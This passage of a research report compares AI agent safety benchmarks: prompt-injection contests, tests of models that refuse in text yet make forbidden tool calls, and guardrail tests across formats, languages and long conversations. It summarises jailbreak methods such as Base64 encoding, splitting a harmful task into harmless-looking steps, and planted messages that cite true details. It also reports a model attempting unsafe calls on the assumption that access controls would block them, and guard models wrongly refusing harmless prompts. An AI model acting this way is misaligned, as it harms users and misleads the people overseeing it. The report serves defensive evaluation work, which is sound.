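| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the risk every time, and by more as the number of attempts grows. On these tests, a low rate per attempt averages over some cases where attacks succeed quickly and others that resist repeated attempts.

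But a person who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, so the probability of success rises as they go. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest between language models in which the attacker saw the full history and the defender started afresh each round. The company, which sells computing services, argues that real agents are in the defender's position because they don't remember the last person who tried. In the Arena, the total number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, so participants were still succeeding at the end.

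The arithmetic also changes when an attacker spreads the 200 attempts across 200 users of the same assistant by sending them all the same email. If each copy has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the attacker gets one victim on average and has a 63% chance of at least one. If the email works on either everybody or nobody, the average is still one victim, but there is a 0.5% chance of 200 victims and a 99.5% chance of none. In that case, the developer might see no successful attacks for months and then a great many in a day.

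### How much the Arena's rates say about real use

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants in the Arena could see the whole conversation and knew the target action.

That description is right about access but too strong in other respects. The average includes careless and repetitive attempts by people who were learning or experimenting, whereas a skilled attacker would send only the best version. The concealment rule also lowers the rates. Each attacker had only one place to plant text, and the contest did not test attacks that build up over several steps.

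Two features of the set-up probably made the models look weaker than the products built on them. The organisers asked the companies to switch off any guard models on their servers, and they disabled private reasoning for most models. The only direct evidence on reasoning comes from the reruns, in which 35% of attacks worked on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. Forged reasoning might work better or worse on a model that produces its own.

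Effort was also uneven across models, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves and participants could spend as long as they liked on whichever model they chose. The researchers found no sign that more people had attacked the models with the highest attack success rates, so the ranking is probably reliable even if the exact percentages are not. But they ran each submission only once, so chance affected some of the results.

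Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and OpenAI and Meta also gave advice. Anthropic's models took the first three places. The models were anonymous during the contest, which limits how far Anthropic's role could have influenced participants.

### Newer models and the 2025 ranking

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the competition every quarter. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists posts up to August 2026 but includes no results from a later round. The best comparison of newer models comes from the benchmark behind the July 2026 figures in the table above. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes it as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering the same three settings as the Arena. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI to replace the 2025 benchmark, on which Claude models had almost no room left to improve.

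| Model | At least one success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Claude models still lead. The Arena had placed the GPT models fairly close behind them, but here GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is ten times that of Opus 5. It is hard to know how much of the wider gap reflects a real change. Anthropic published these figures for its own and competitors' models, using a benchmark it helped to build. The Arena's organisers also gave each developer the attacks on its own models. A new model trained on those attacks could resist similar ones and still be vulnerable to others, as several defences in Nasr and colleagues' study were.

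A second set of results gives some independent support for Claude's first place in 2025, but less for the rest of that ranking. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists attack success rates from May 2026 of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% for Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% for GLM-5 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude is first and Gemini last, as in 2025, but the Kimi model now beats the GPT model. Gemini's position also varies between tests. In the Arena's reruns, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, about a third of the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer in late 2026 can reasonably expect a Claude model to resist planted text better than most rivals, but has little basis for ranking the others without testing the specific version in the setting where it will be used.

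## Paired tests of refusals in text and in tool calls

Public contests like the Arena test whether an agent follows a stranger's instructions. A guardrail also has to stop harmful requests from the agent's own user, and it may do so in conversation but fail when the model has a tool to carry them out. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered two explanations for uneven refusals: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They studied chatbots, but both ideas lead to predictions about agents.

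Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but a prompt can make these objectives compete. In one attack, the prompt told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in ordinary text, so the model tended to answer the request. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the attack stopped working.

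Mismatched generalisation arises because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an apparently random string, but its safety training had probably never covered them, and it often complied. Wei and colleagues listed requests for JSON, the structured data format agents usually use for tool calls, as another likely gap. Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the study's harmful prompts.

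If competing objectives explain an agent's harmful tool calls, a system prompt that pushes the model to use its tools should increase them, and a safety reminder should reduce them. If mismatched generalisation explains them, they should appear even without such a prompt, and training a model to refuse in text should do little to stop them. The predictions overlap because a tool gives the model both a new way to be helpful and a new output format. Both explanations could be right. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two together as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers still don't understand well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation again by combining attacks that models resist individually.

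### What a matched pair can show

A researcher can ask a model for a student's confidential record, first with no tools and then with a tool that retrieves records. If everything else is the same and the model refuses in chat but retrieves the record with the tool, that is evidence that the tool changed the decision. A model that complies both times has a weak but consistent guardrail, so researchers often count only the requests that the model refused in chat and measure how many of those led to a harmful tool call. The same method works for guard models and for agents that receive new information partway through a task.

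It is difficult to build a pair of tests that differ only in whether the system is a chatbot or an agent. A request written for an agent ("use the records tool") may make no sense in a chatbot test, and rewording it introduces a second difference. A chatbot may also decline only because it cannot fetch the record, which a careless scorer could mistake for a safety refusal.

A researcher can instead give the model its tool in every run and compare its text with its tool calls. This avoids the rewording problem and shows whether a written refusal is a reliable sign that the agent did nothing harmful. This design can't show what the model would have done without the tool.

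Kumar and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of chatbots and browser agents. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), harmful requests succeeded with GPT-4o 12% of the time in chat, 74% when the model controlled a browser and received the request directly, and 100% when the researchers combined several attacks. The survey also covers Chiang and colleagues (2025), whose web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks that the underlying model always refused in chat. These gaps are large, but they could have several causes. A browser agent reads web pages, works through a task in steps and usually has a longer system prompt than a chatbot, and any of these differences could weaken a refusal.

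### The GAP benchmark

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what six models said with the tool calls they made. The models acted as assistants in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five simulated tools, such as one that queried clinical data, and the data contained planted personal details. For each domain, the researchers wrote two legitimate scenarios and seven harmful ones, most of which used a known manipulation such as a false claim of authority. They ran every scenario three times with each combination of three system prompts, two wordings of the request and three levels of enforcement. This gave 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them on harmful scenarios.

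Software scored each run on four measures:

- **TC-safe:** the model attempted no forbidden tool call.
- **T-safe:** the model's final answer contained a refusal and none of the planted personal details.
- **GAP:** the run was T-safe but not TC-safe, so the model refused in writing and also attempted a forbidden call.
- **LEAK:** the model attempted a forbidden call and its answer contained planted personal details.

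A run can't count as both GAP and LEAK, because GAP requires an answer without personal details. A low GAP rate isn't necessarily good, since a model that never refuses anything would score zero.

GPT-5.2 with a system prompt that encouraged tool use had the highest GAP rate, 28%. It gave a T-safe answer in 266 of about 750 runs, and in 211 of those it also attempted a forbidden call. The GAP rate is the 211 runs as a share of all runs. As a share of the 266 T-safe runs, they come to 79.3%, which is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to trust a written refusal in an agent's log.

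The 79.3% figure should be compared with how often the model attempted forbidden calls when it didn't refuse. GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 84% of all runs in this condition, which implies a rate of roughly 87% in runs without a T-safe answer. Its refusals were therefore a poor guide to whether it had attempted a forbidden call. Under the same system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted one in 7.2% of runs with a refusal and, based on the published rates, in roughly half of the others, so its refusals were much more informative.

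Many GAP cases may be less contradictory than the measure's name suggests. The software judged the text only after all the tool calls had finished, so a model that looked up a record, saw that it was confidential and declined to repeat it would count as a GAP case. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, but argue that the lookup is already a violation. They add that 167 of the 219 GAP cases under the safety-focused prompt involved just one forbidden call, which they consider hard to explain as exploration. But one lookup followed by a refusal is what one would expect from a model that changed course after reading the data.

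Other runs don't fit that account, including some in which GPT-5.2 replaced social security numbers with placeholders in its answer but passed the real numbers to a tool.

### Three sentences in the system prompt

The system prompts differed only at the end. The neutral version told the assistant to use its tools to help with the request. The safety version added three sentences telling it to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal. The tool-encouraging version added three sentences telling it to call the relevant tools first and use them proactively. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of harmful scenarios in which the model attempted no forbidden call. The last column repeats the neutral condition but counts only runs with at least one tool call.

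| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging | Neutral, runs with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 11% |

The wording of the system prompt changed the rate by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2, with the other models in between. Of the 18 comparisons between pairs of prompts, 16 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A safety score measured under one system prompt is therefore weak evidence of the safety of a product that uses another.

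This is roughly what we would expect from competing objectives. But the test is somewhat unfair to models under the tool-encouraging prompt. In four of the six domains, any call to a tool that returned sensitive data counted as forbidden, so the developer was telling the model to do what the benchmark penalised. A model that complied put the developer's instructions above its own caution. Whether that is a failure of the model or of the prompt depends partly on how failure is defined.

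DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, and its safe rate rose from 21% to 50% when the prompt encouraged tool use. The rate rose because the model used tools less, making no tool calls in 35% of runs under the tool-encouraging prompt, compared with 7% under the neutral one. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain the drop in tool use.

### Enforcement and attempts

The study compared three levels of enforcement to test whether software rules change what models try to do. At the first level, nothing monitored the tools; at the second, software recorded violations without intervening; at the third, it blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from what the tools returned. Under the neutral prompt, blocking reduced the LEAK rate for every model, by between 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM-4.7. It made no detectable difference to how often any model attempted a forbidden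 call, though the study could not have detected a change smaller than about 10 to 13 points.

Cartagena and Teixeira interpret this as a lack of deterrence. But the design almost guarantees the result, because a model learned about the blocking only when the software rejected a call, and that call had already been counted as an attempt. To test deterrence, researchers would have to tell the model about the rules in advance or measure whether it tried again after the first rejection. The fall in leaks is more useful to a developer, since it shows that the rules worked even on models that kept making forbidden calls.

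A model may also behave differently when it only assumes that access controls are enforced. In one infrastructure scenario, Claude's reasoning correctly identified the request as a manipulation, but the model then tried to read four production secrets, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The controls were active in that run and blocked the calls. A keyword classifier labelled 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as recognising a risk and then acting anyway. Nobody checked the classifier against human labels, so the proportion is only a rough guide. If this pattern is common, a developer who relies on the model to be careful may be using one that attempts unsafe calls on the assumption that the developer's controls will block them.

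### Safer judgement or fewer tool calls

An agent that makes no tool calls can't make a forbidden one. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of harmful runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one tool call, the models' safe rates fell from 21–80% to 11–24% (last column of the table). They conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement about which calls are safe.

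The narrower range is a reason not to rank models by their unadjusted scores, but the adjustment excludes most of the runs in which the model made the right decision. When someone asks for a confidential record and the only relevant tools return confidential records, the safe response is usually to call no tool. The adjustment leaves out runs with no tool call, so the runs that remain are mostly ones in which the model's judgement had already failed.

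Legitimate requests can help show whether a model is cautious or merely inactive, as utility scores do in the injection benchmarks, but GAP's legitimate scenarios do this only partly. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 such runs and DeepSeek made them in 14.2%, but these figures count forbidden calls rather than completed tasks, so a model that ignored every legitimate request would also have scored perfectly.

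### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) adds the chat-only run that GAP lacks. It describes GAP as running each request once in plain chat and once with tools, but GAP gives the model tools throughout. The new benchmark has 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request comes in three versions: plain chat, an ordinary request with tools, and a request with tools that adds pressure, such as the user claiming to be a senior doctor with special access. This gives 384 harmful triples for each of five open-weight models.

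Their main measure, conditioned divergence, uses only the triples in which the model refused in chat:

Conditioned divergence = (triples refused in chat with an unsafe tool call) ÷ (all triples refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%. Because this percentage covers only the requests a model refused in chat, a model doesn't get a better score just for rarely refusing there. It would if the researchers subtracted its rate of safe behaviour with tools from its refusal rate in chat.

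The last column below, calculated from the published rates, shows how often each model made an unsafe call on the requests it had not refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
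| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

In every model, a request refused in chat was less likely to produce an unsafe tool call. Some of what the models learned about refusing seems to carry over to tool calls, more clearly in Llama than in Qwen. Command-R's low divergence is also partly due to tool avoidance. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools on just 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

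Adding pressure raised the divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, left it unchanged for Llama and Command-R, and slightly lowered it for Gemma. A safety-focused system prompt lowered the divergence in all five models, though Qwen's was still 39%. Encouraging tool use raised it in Mistral and Command-R and lowered it in the other three. Competing objectives explain the effect of the safety prompts better than they explain these mixed results.

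Gupta and colleagues conclude that the tool setting itself causes the failures, because the failures appear without any pressure. Their design can't establish this, since the wording changed along with the tools. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the other prompts included explicit instructions to use particular ones. Even a polite instruction to use the patient-record tool is a form of pressure. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers accept that they can't separate the effect of having a tool from the effect of the wording.

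Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by using identical prompts with and without tools. They asked two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to transfer money under a rule that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get around it. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rule. With a transfer tool, it broke or tried to break the rule in 63% of the simplest cases and in 85% of cases where the request described the payment as an internal adjustment. Mistral's figures with the tool were 0% and 76%. In one example, one of the models (the paper doesn't say which) refused to send $2,000 in chat, then sent two payments of $1,000 when it had the tool.

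This is stronger evidence that the tool matters, though the text condition measures bad advice and the tool condition can measure actual transfers. The paper's abstract also overstates the contrast by claiming that both models complied perfectly in text. Mistral gave advice that broke the rule in 18% of cases involving arithmetic and 18% of those involving an emergency. The emergency results are also hard to explain by competing objectives. An emergency should make a model more eager to help, yet Llama broke the rule with the tool in only 12% of these cases, far less often than in the simplest ones.

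Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs on the arithmetic cases and completed one in 41%. They take the difference as evidence that outside guardrails hide half of a model's unsafe attempts. But the difference may come from how they divided the runs, not from the model. They ran 50 cases with blocking switched on and 50 with it switched off. If Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 41 of the 50 cases under each setting, there would be 82 attempts in 100 runs but only 41 completed transfers, because only half of the runs allowed a transfer to go through.

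### A weaker refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside their five models for the cause of the divergence. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers find such a direction by subtracting the average activations for benign requests from the average for harmful ones. They can then measure how far the activations for a new prompt extend in that direction. The model usually refuses when this value is high.

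Tools may weaken this signal, which could explain why a refusal in chat doesn't carry over to tool calls. The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, all except Llama. It was also lower before unsafe calls in all five. Given one run with an unsafe call and one without, the signal could be used to tell which was which between 76% and 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

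The researchers then tested whether the weaker signal was a cause. In each run with tools, they set the signal to its value for the matching chat prompt, a technique called activation patching.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Prevented because the model called no tool | Remaining calls that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 13% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 9% | 96% |
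| Command-R-7B | 34% | 29% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 87% | 80% |

Restoring the signal prevented a minority of unsafe calls in every model except Gemma, which had made relatively few to begin with. In most of the prevented cases the model stopped using tools, and in very few it made a safer call instead. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how carefully it acts. This would also explain why it predicted unsafe calls so well. Between 73% and 100% of the models' calls on harmful requests were unsafe, so anything that predicts a call will also predict an unsafe one.

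Patching fixed only part of the problem, perhaps because refusal depends on more than one direction, or on other layers of the model and other positions in the text. The direction may also be a poor measure of refusal in some of these models. Removing it should have made them refuse less in chat, but Qwen and Gemma refused more. Only Command-R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves behaviour on harmless prompts largely unchanged. The chat and tool prompts were also worded differently, so the restored value came from a slightly different request.

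Strengthening the signal further is not a practical defence either. At the highest setting that still produced coherent text, Qwen made unsafe calls on 24% of harmful requests, down from 54%, but it also used tools on fewer benign requests, 48% instead of 66%. In Mistral and Llama, a setting that stopped nearly all unsafe calls also stopped about nine in ten benign ones.

### One case in 1,600 runs

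Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, found almost no contradictions between text and tool calls. They ran 400 scenarios on each of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without a guardrail. The agents took unsafe actions in 10.6% of the 1,600 runs, but only one run combined a refusal in text with an unsafe call. In that run, Claude refused to give a password file insecure permissions, then set different permissions that were still inappropriate.

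Verma and colleagues suggest that newer models may have improved, that their own scenarios separated safe from unsafe requests more clearly, and that they defined the contradiction more strictly. Improvement in newer models can't be the main reason, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. It had a GAP rate of 21% under Cartagena and Teixeira's neutral prompt but no cases in its 400 runs in Verma and colleagues' study.

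The scenarios explain more of the difference. GPT-5.2 acted unsafely in 8% of Verma and colleagues' runs, compared with 69% of GAP's harmful runs under the neutral prompt. GAP's harmful scenarios mostly used manipulations, and its system prompt told the model to use the available tools, while Verma and colleagues told it only to be a helpful assistant. Fewer unsafe calls mean fewer chances for a refusal to accompany one. But this doesn't account for the whole difference. In GAP, about 30% of GPT-5.2's unsafe runs under the neutral prompt also had a written refusal. At that rate, its roughly 32 unsafe runs in Verma and colleagues' test would have included about ten such cases, but there were none.

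Different definitions of a contradiction may account for much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Verma and colleagues required the refusal and the call to be simultaneous, whereas GAP also counts cases where a model retrieves the data and then declines to reveal it. If most GAP cases are of that kind, the studies may disagree more about what to call a contradiction than about how models behave. Cartagena and Teixeira have published their transcripts, so other researchers could score them by the stricter definition.

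A single contradiction in 1,600 runs also doesn't show that written refusals are reliable, because Verma and colleagues don't report how many refusals there were. One contradiction would be reassuring if the models refused 800 times, but not if they refused only ten times. The researchers, who make a product that checks tool calls before they run, still argue for such checks because nearly all the unsafe calls they recorded came without a refusal.

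The two studies agree more closely on differences between models. Verma and colleagues tested a guardrail that decided whether to allow tool calls by evaluating only the model's text. It reduced unsafe actions from 8.0% to 2.4% for Claude but only from 8.0% to 7.2% for GPT-5.2. This fits GAP's finding that refusals from an earlier Claude model were much more informative than GPT-5.2's.

The paper's claim that better behaviour in text doesn't transfer to tool calls has less support. GPT-5.3 failed less often than GPT-5.2 on text (9.4% compared with 17.0%) but made twice as many unsafe tool calls. However, the text score combined eight qualities, including transparency and inclusivity, on which nearly all the models' answers did badly, so it doesn't measure how well a model refuses harmful requests.

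### Whether refusal training carries over

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, directly tested the prediction about training. They gave seven small open-weight models a tool that fetches a web page. Each request to use a particular page for a harmful purpose was paired with a benign request to summarize the same page. The models called the tool for 95% to 100% of the summary requests. For the harmful requests, the rate ranged from 8% for Mistral-7B to 90% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Since the page was the same within each pair, the models must have been responding to the request.

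The researchers then varied parts of 147 harmful requests to see what the decision depended on. Neutralising the requested action, such as producing a substance, changed the rate of tool calls by an average of 19 percentage points. Neutralising the topic changed it by 8 points, and removing details such as a demand for step-by-step instructions changed it by 7. The action mattered most in six of the seven models. These edits also altered the wording and sometimes made the request less natural, so the 19 points don't measure the effect of harmful intent alone.

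Of the harmful calls that the models made, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn. The 79.3% for GPT-5.2 in GAP is instead the share of refusals that came with a harmful call. A closer comparison is the share of GPT-5.2's unsafe runs that included a refusal, which was also about a third in the condition that produced the 79.3%.

Nawal and colleagues tested whether safety training in text affects tool calls by training each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 benign requests paired with ordinary answers. The examples contained no tool calls and did not overlap with the test requests. In three models, the rate of harmful calls fell sharply, and the models still fetched pages for at least 94.9% of benign requests.

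| Model | Harmful calls before training | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 19.6 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 54.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 61.5 |

Refusals learned in text transferred only partly to tool calls. After training, Mistral-Nemo still called the tool for about 28% of the harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B for about half. These results count against a strict version of mismatched generalisation, in which refusals learned in text have no effect on tool calls, but they are consistent with a weaker version in which the effect is partial.

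Training damaged the other four models in ways that a researcher could easily mistake for safety. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fetched pages for only 80.7% of benign requests. Qwen2.5-7B began to produce repeated fragments of tool calls, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for benign requests. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with a single recipe, so a different recipe might have worked on these four or failed on the other three.

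Fetching a web page is also less serious than transferring money, and an agent that doesn't fetch one can still do harm. Before any extra training, Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, so it would have ranked as the safest in a test that counted only tool calls. But it often answered the other requests from what it already knew, and 67.2% of its responses overall were harmful.

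## Tests of guardrails under other changes of context

The same harmful request may reach a guardrail in another language, inside a log of an agent's actions, or twenty messages into a conversation. None of these changes makes the request safer, so the guardrail should make the same decision each time. An invariance test checks whether it does. A sensitivity test adds a fact that should change the decision. For example, an agent may be right to leave an unfamiliar process on a file server for a person to review, but it would be wrong to wait once the process starts encrypting the company's files. Developers need both tests, because a guardrail that blocks every request would pass the invariance test.

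### One case in several formats

Many guard models learned to classify single chat messages, but in an agent they have to read long records of tool calls and results. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a guard model's decisions independent of format. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, each with a user's prompt or a model's response. They had a language model rewrite each case as a longer conversation, as the record of one agent's actions, and as the record of several agents working together. They then trained a small guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, to represent all versions of a case similarly and give them the same label. The training also penalised the model for being more confident about one version than its accuracy on the others justified.

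They then tested it on three benchmarks whose formats differed from the training data. ATBench contains long records of agents at work, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench test whether a model can tell if behaviour breaks a policy supplied with the case. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The training raised the score by 57 points on ATBench, 61 on PolicyGuardBench and 18 on DynaBench. Since the maximum is 100, the original model can't have scored more than about 40 on PolicyGuardBench. On ordinary prompts and responses, the average score fell by less than half a point.

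Guard models built for one format had similar trouble with others. PolicyGuard-4B did well on the policy benchmark it was made for but failed on ATBench. For every public guard model in the study, confidence also differed from actual accuracy by more than 30 points on at least one of the new formats. This gap matters when software blocks automatically at high confidence and sends only the doubtful cases to a person. Unfamiliar formats may also partly explain why chat-safety classifiers did badly on INFUSE's tool results.

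The three benchmarks contain different cases, so some of the low scores may reflect harder cases and not just unfamiliar formats. F1 also penalizes false alarms fairly lightly. If half the cases in a benchmark are unsafe, a model that flags everything scores 67. A more direct test of invariance would be to write new cases in all five formats and measure how often a guard model gives every version of a case the same label.

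### Changing the language

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language models' safeguards varied by language. The best evidence on agents, from *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), suggests a weaker effect. That study tested whether agents would carry out illegal tasks over a series of messages in several languages. An automated attacker broke each task into steps, posed as a harmless user, and adapted its follow-up messages to the agent's replies. Separate judge models tracked how many steps the agent had completed. Agents completed much more of the illegal tasks under this method than with a single prompt, but the language of the conversation had no strong effect.

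An agent might be easier to persuade in a less common language but also worse at using its tools, and the two effects could cancel out. To check this, the researchers gave harmless tasks to Qwen3-Next, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model did about equally well in every language, so lower ability doesn't seem to mask weaker safeguards, at least in these three models. However, a persistent attacker may eventually succeed in any language, which would make differences in the first response harder to see. The result is therefore more reassuring about persistent attacks than about how a guardrail handles a single message.

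*MAPS* (2025) used a stricter design that changed only the input language and kept the agent, its tools and its instructions the same. The researchers ran each agent three times in each of 12 languages and reported the effect as the English score minus the average of the other 11. This average can hide a serious weakness in a single language. If attacks succeeded 22 percentage points more often in one language than in English, and as often as in English in the other ten, the reported difference would be only two points.

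A single change of language can combine several effects. An agent might receive a request in Ukrainian, read a page in English and reply in Telugu. *Disentangling Language Effects* therefore varies the languages of the request, the page and the reply independently. It also distinguishes refusing for safety reasons from what it calls language deflection, where the agent declines because it has difficulty with the language. Both count as "no harmful output" in a simple test, but a slightly better translation could remove the deflection.

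### Position, trigger words and over-blocking

Attack tests can't measure how often a guardrail blocks legitimate work, which is called over-blocking. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless prompts, so every refusal counted as an error. In one experiment, they put two unrelated exam questions in the same prompt and compared how often Llama 3 and Mistral refused the first and the second, before and after StruQ and SecAlign training. The results below are for MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects.

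| Model | Refusals, first question | Refusals, second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, original | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so a model can learn to reject whatever comes second, regardless of its content. In another test with five questions in each prompt, the StruQ version of Mistral became less likely to answer with each successive question.

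These refusals are clearly wrong if the user asked both questions, as people often do in a single message. But StruQ and SecAlign are supposed to make a model ignore a second instruction that arrives in outside text, even a harmless one, so whether the model should answer the second question depends on who wrote it. A fairer test would put the same question once in the user's message and once in a retrieved document, and check that the model answers it only when it comes from the user.

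The same researchers tested whether guard models react to words that are common in attacks, such as "override". They report that such words increase false refusals by up to 50 percentage points. That figure comes from comparing 113 prompts that contain the words with a separate set of harmless prompts, which may differ in other ways. They also ran a paired test, removing the words from the same prompts.

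| Guard model | False refusals with the words | False refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words explain more than half of ProtectAI's false refusals and most of PromptGuard 2's, but almost none of Deepset's. Deepset also rejected 66% of the ordinary harmless prompts in the other set. The words affect Deepset less than ProtectAI only because Deepset rejects most prompts with or without them.

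The study's third claim is that defensive training makes models worse on unfamiliar topics. Most of the supporting accuracy figures match the averages of the first and second questions in the earlier experiment, so they largely reflect the same position effect. On MMLU, for example, StruQ training reduced Llama 3's accuracy from 68% to 60% on the first question, but from 62% to 5% on the second. The 8-point drop on the first question is the better estimate of any effect of topic.

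### Longer conversations

A user can also spread a harmful task over several messages. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the other Li, Yu and colleagues cited in this report) tested agents on 365 harmful tasks, each written both as a single request and as a conversation, with an average of 3.2 messages per conversation. The tasks used a file system, a browser, a database, the note-taking service Notion and a command line. In some conversations, the user gives a destructive command a harmless nickname and later asks the agent to run it by that name. In others, the harm comes from a series of steps that each look ordinary. GPT-4.1 judged whether the agent had completed the harmful task, and its judgments agreed with human labels 93.5% of the time.

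All six models completed more of the harmful tasks in the longer form. The average increase was 16 percentage points, ranging from 9 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek had less room for an increase because it already completed about 80% of the tasks when they came as a single request. GPT-5.2 completed 51% of the tasks in the longer form.

The goal is the same in both forms, so a consistent guardrail would block both. But each message in the longer form reveals less about the goal than the single request does, so the comparison combines the effects of length and disguise. The researchers partly separated these effects by inserting simple, unrelated tasks between the original messages in a further test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 70 tasks. The agent completed more harmful tasks as the number of messages grew, but splitting the harmful task itself into more steps had a larger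 effect than adding unrelated tasks. Length therefore seems to weaken the guardrail even without further disguise, although this test covers only one model and the harmful tasks were already split into several parts.

These results also show why a guard model needs to check earlier messages along with each new one. A request to run "backup" looks harmless unless the guard model also has the earlier message that defined what "backup" does. The team's proposed defence, ToolShield, works inside the agent. Before using a new tool, the agent tries out risky uses in a simulated environment and writes itself a list of lessons. The researchers report that this reduced attack success on the longer tasks by 30% on average.

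Earlier messages can help an attacker even when the user wrote all of them in good faith. In *ContextLure*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can read a user's conversation with an agent, perhaps through a malicious plugin, but can't change it. The attacker picks out a true detail, such as a failed bank transfer, and cites it in a later planted message as a reason to send money. The failed transfer doesn't authorise a new one to the attacker's account, so the agent should refuse just as it would without the reference.

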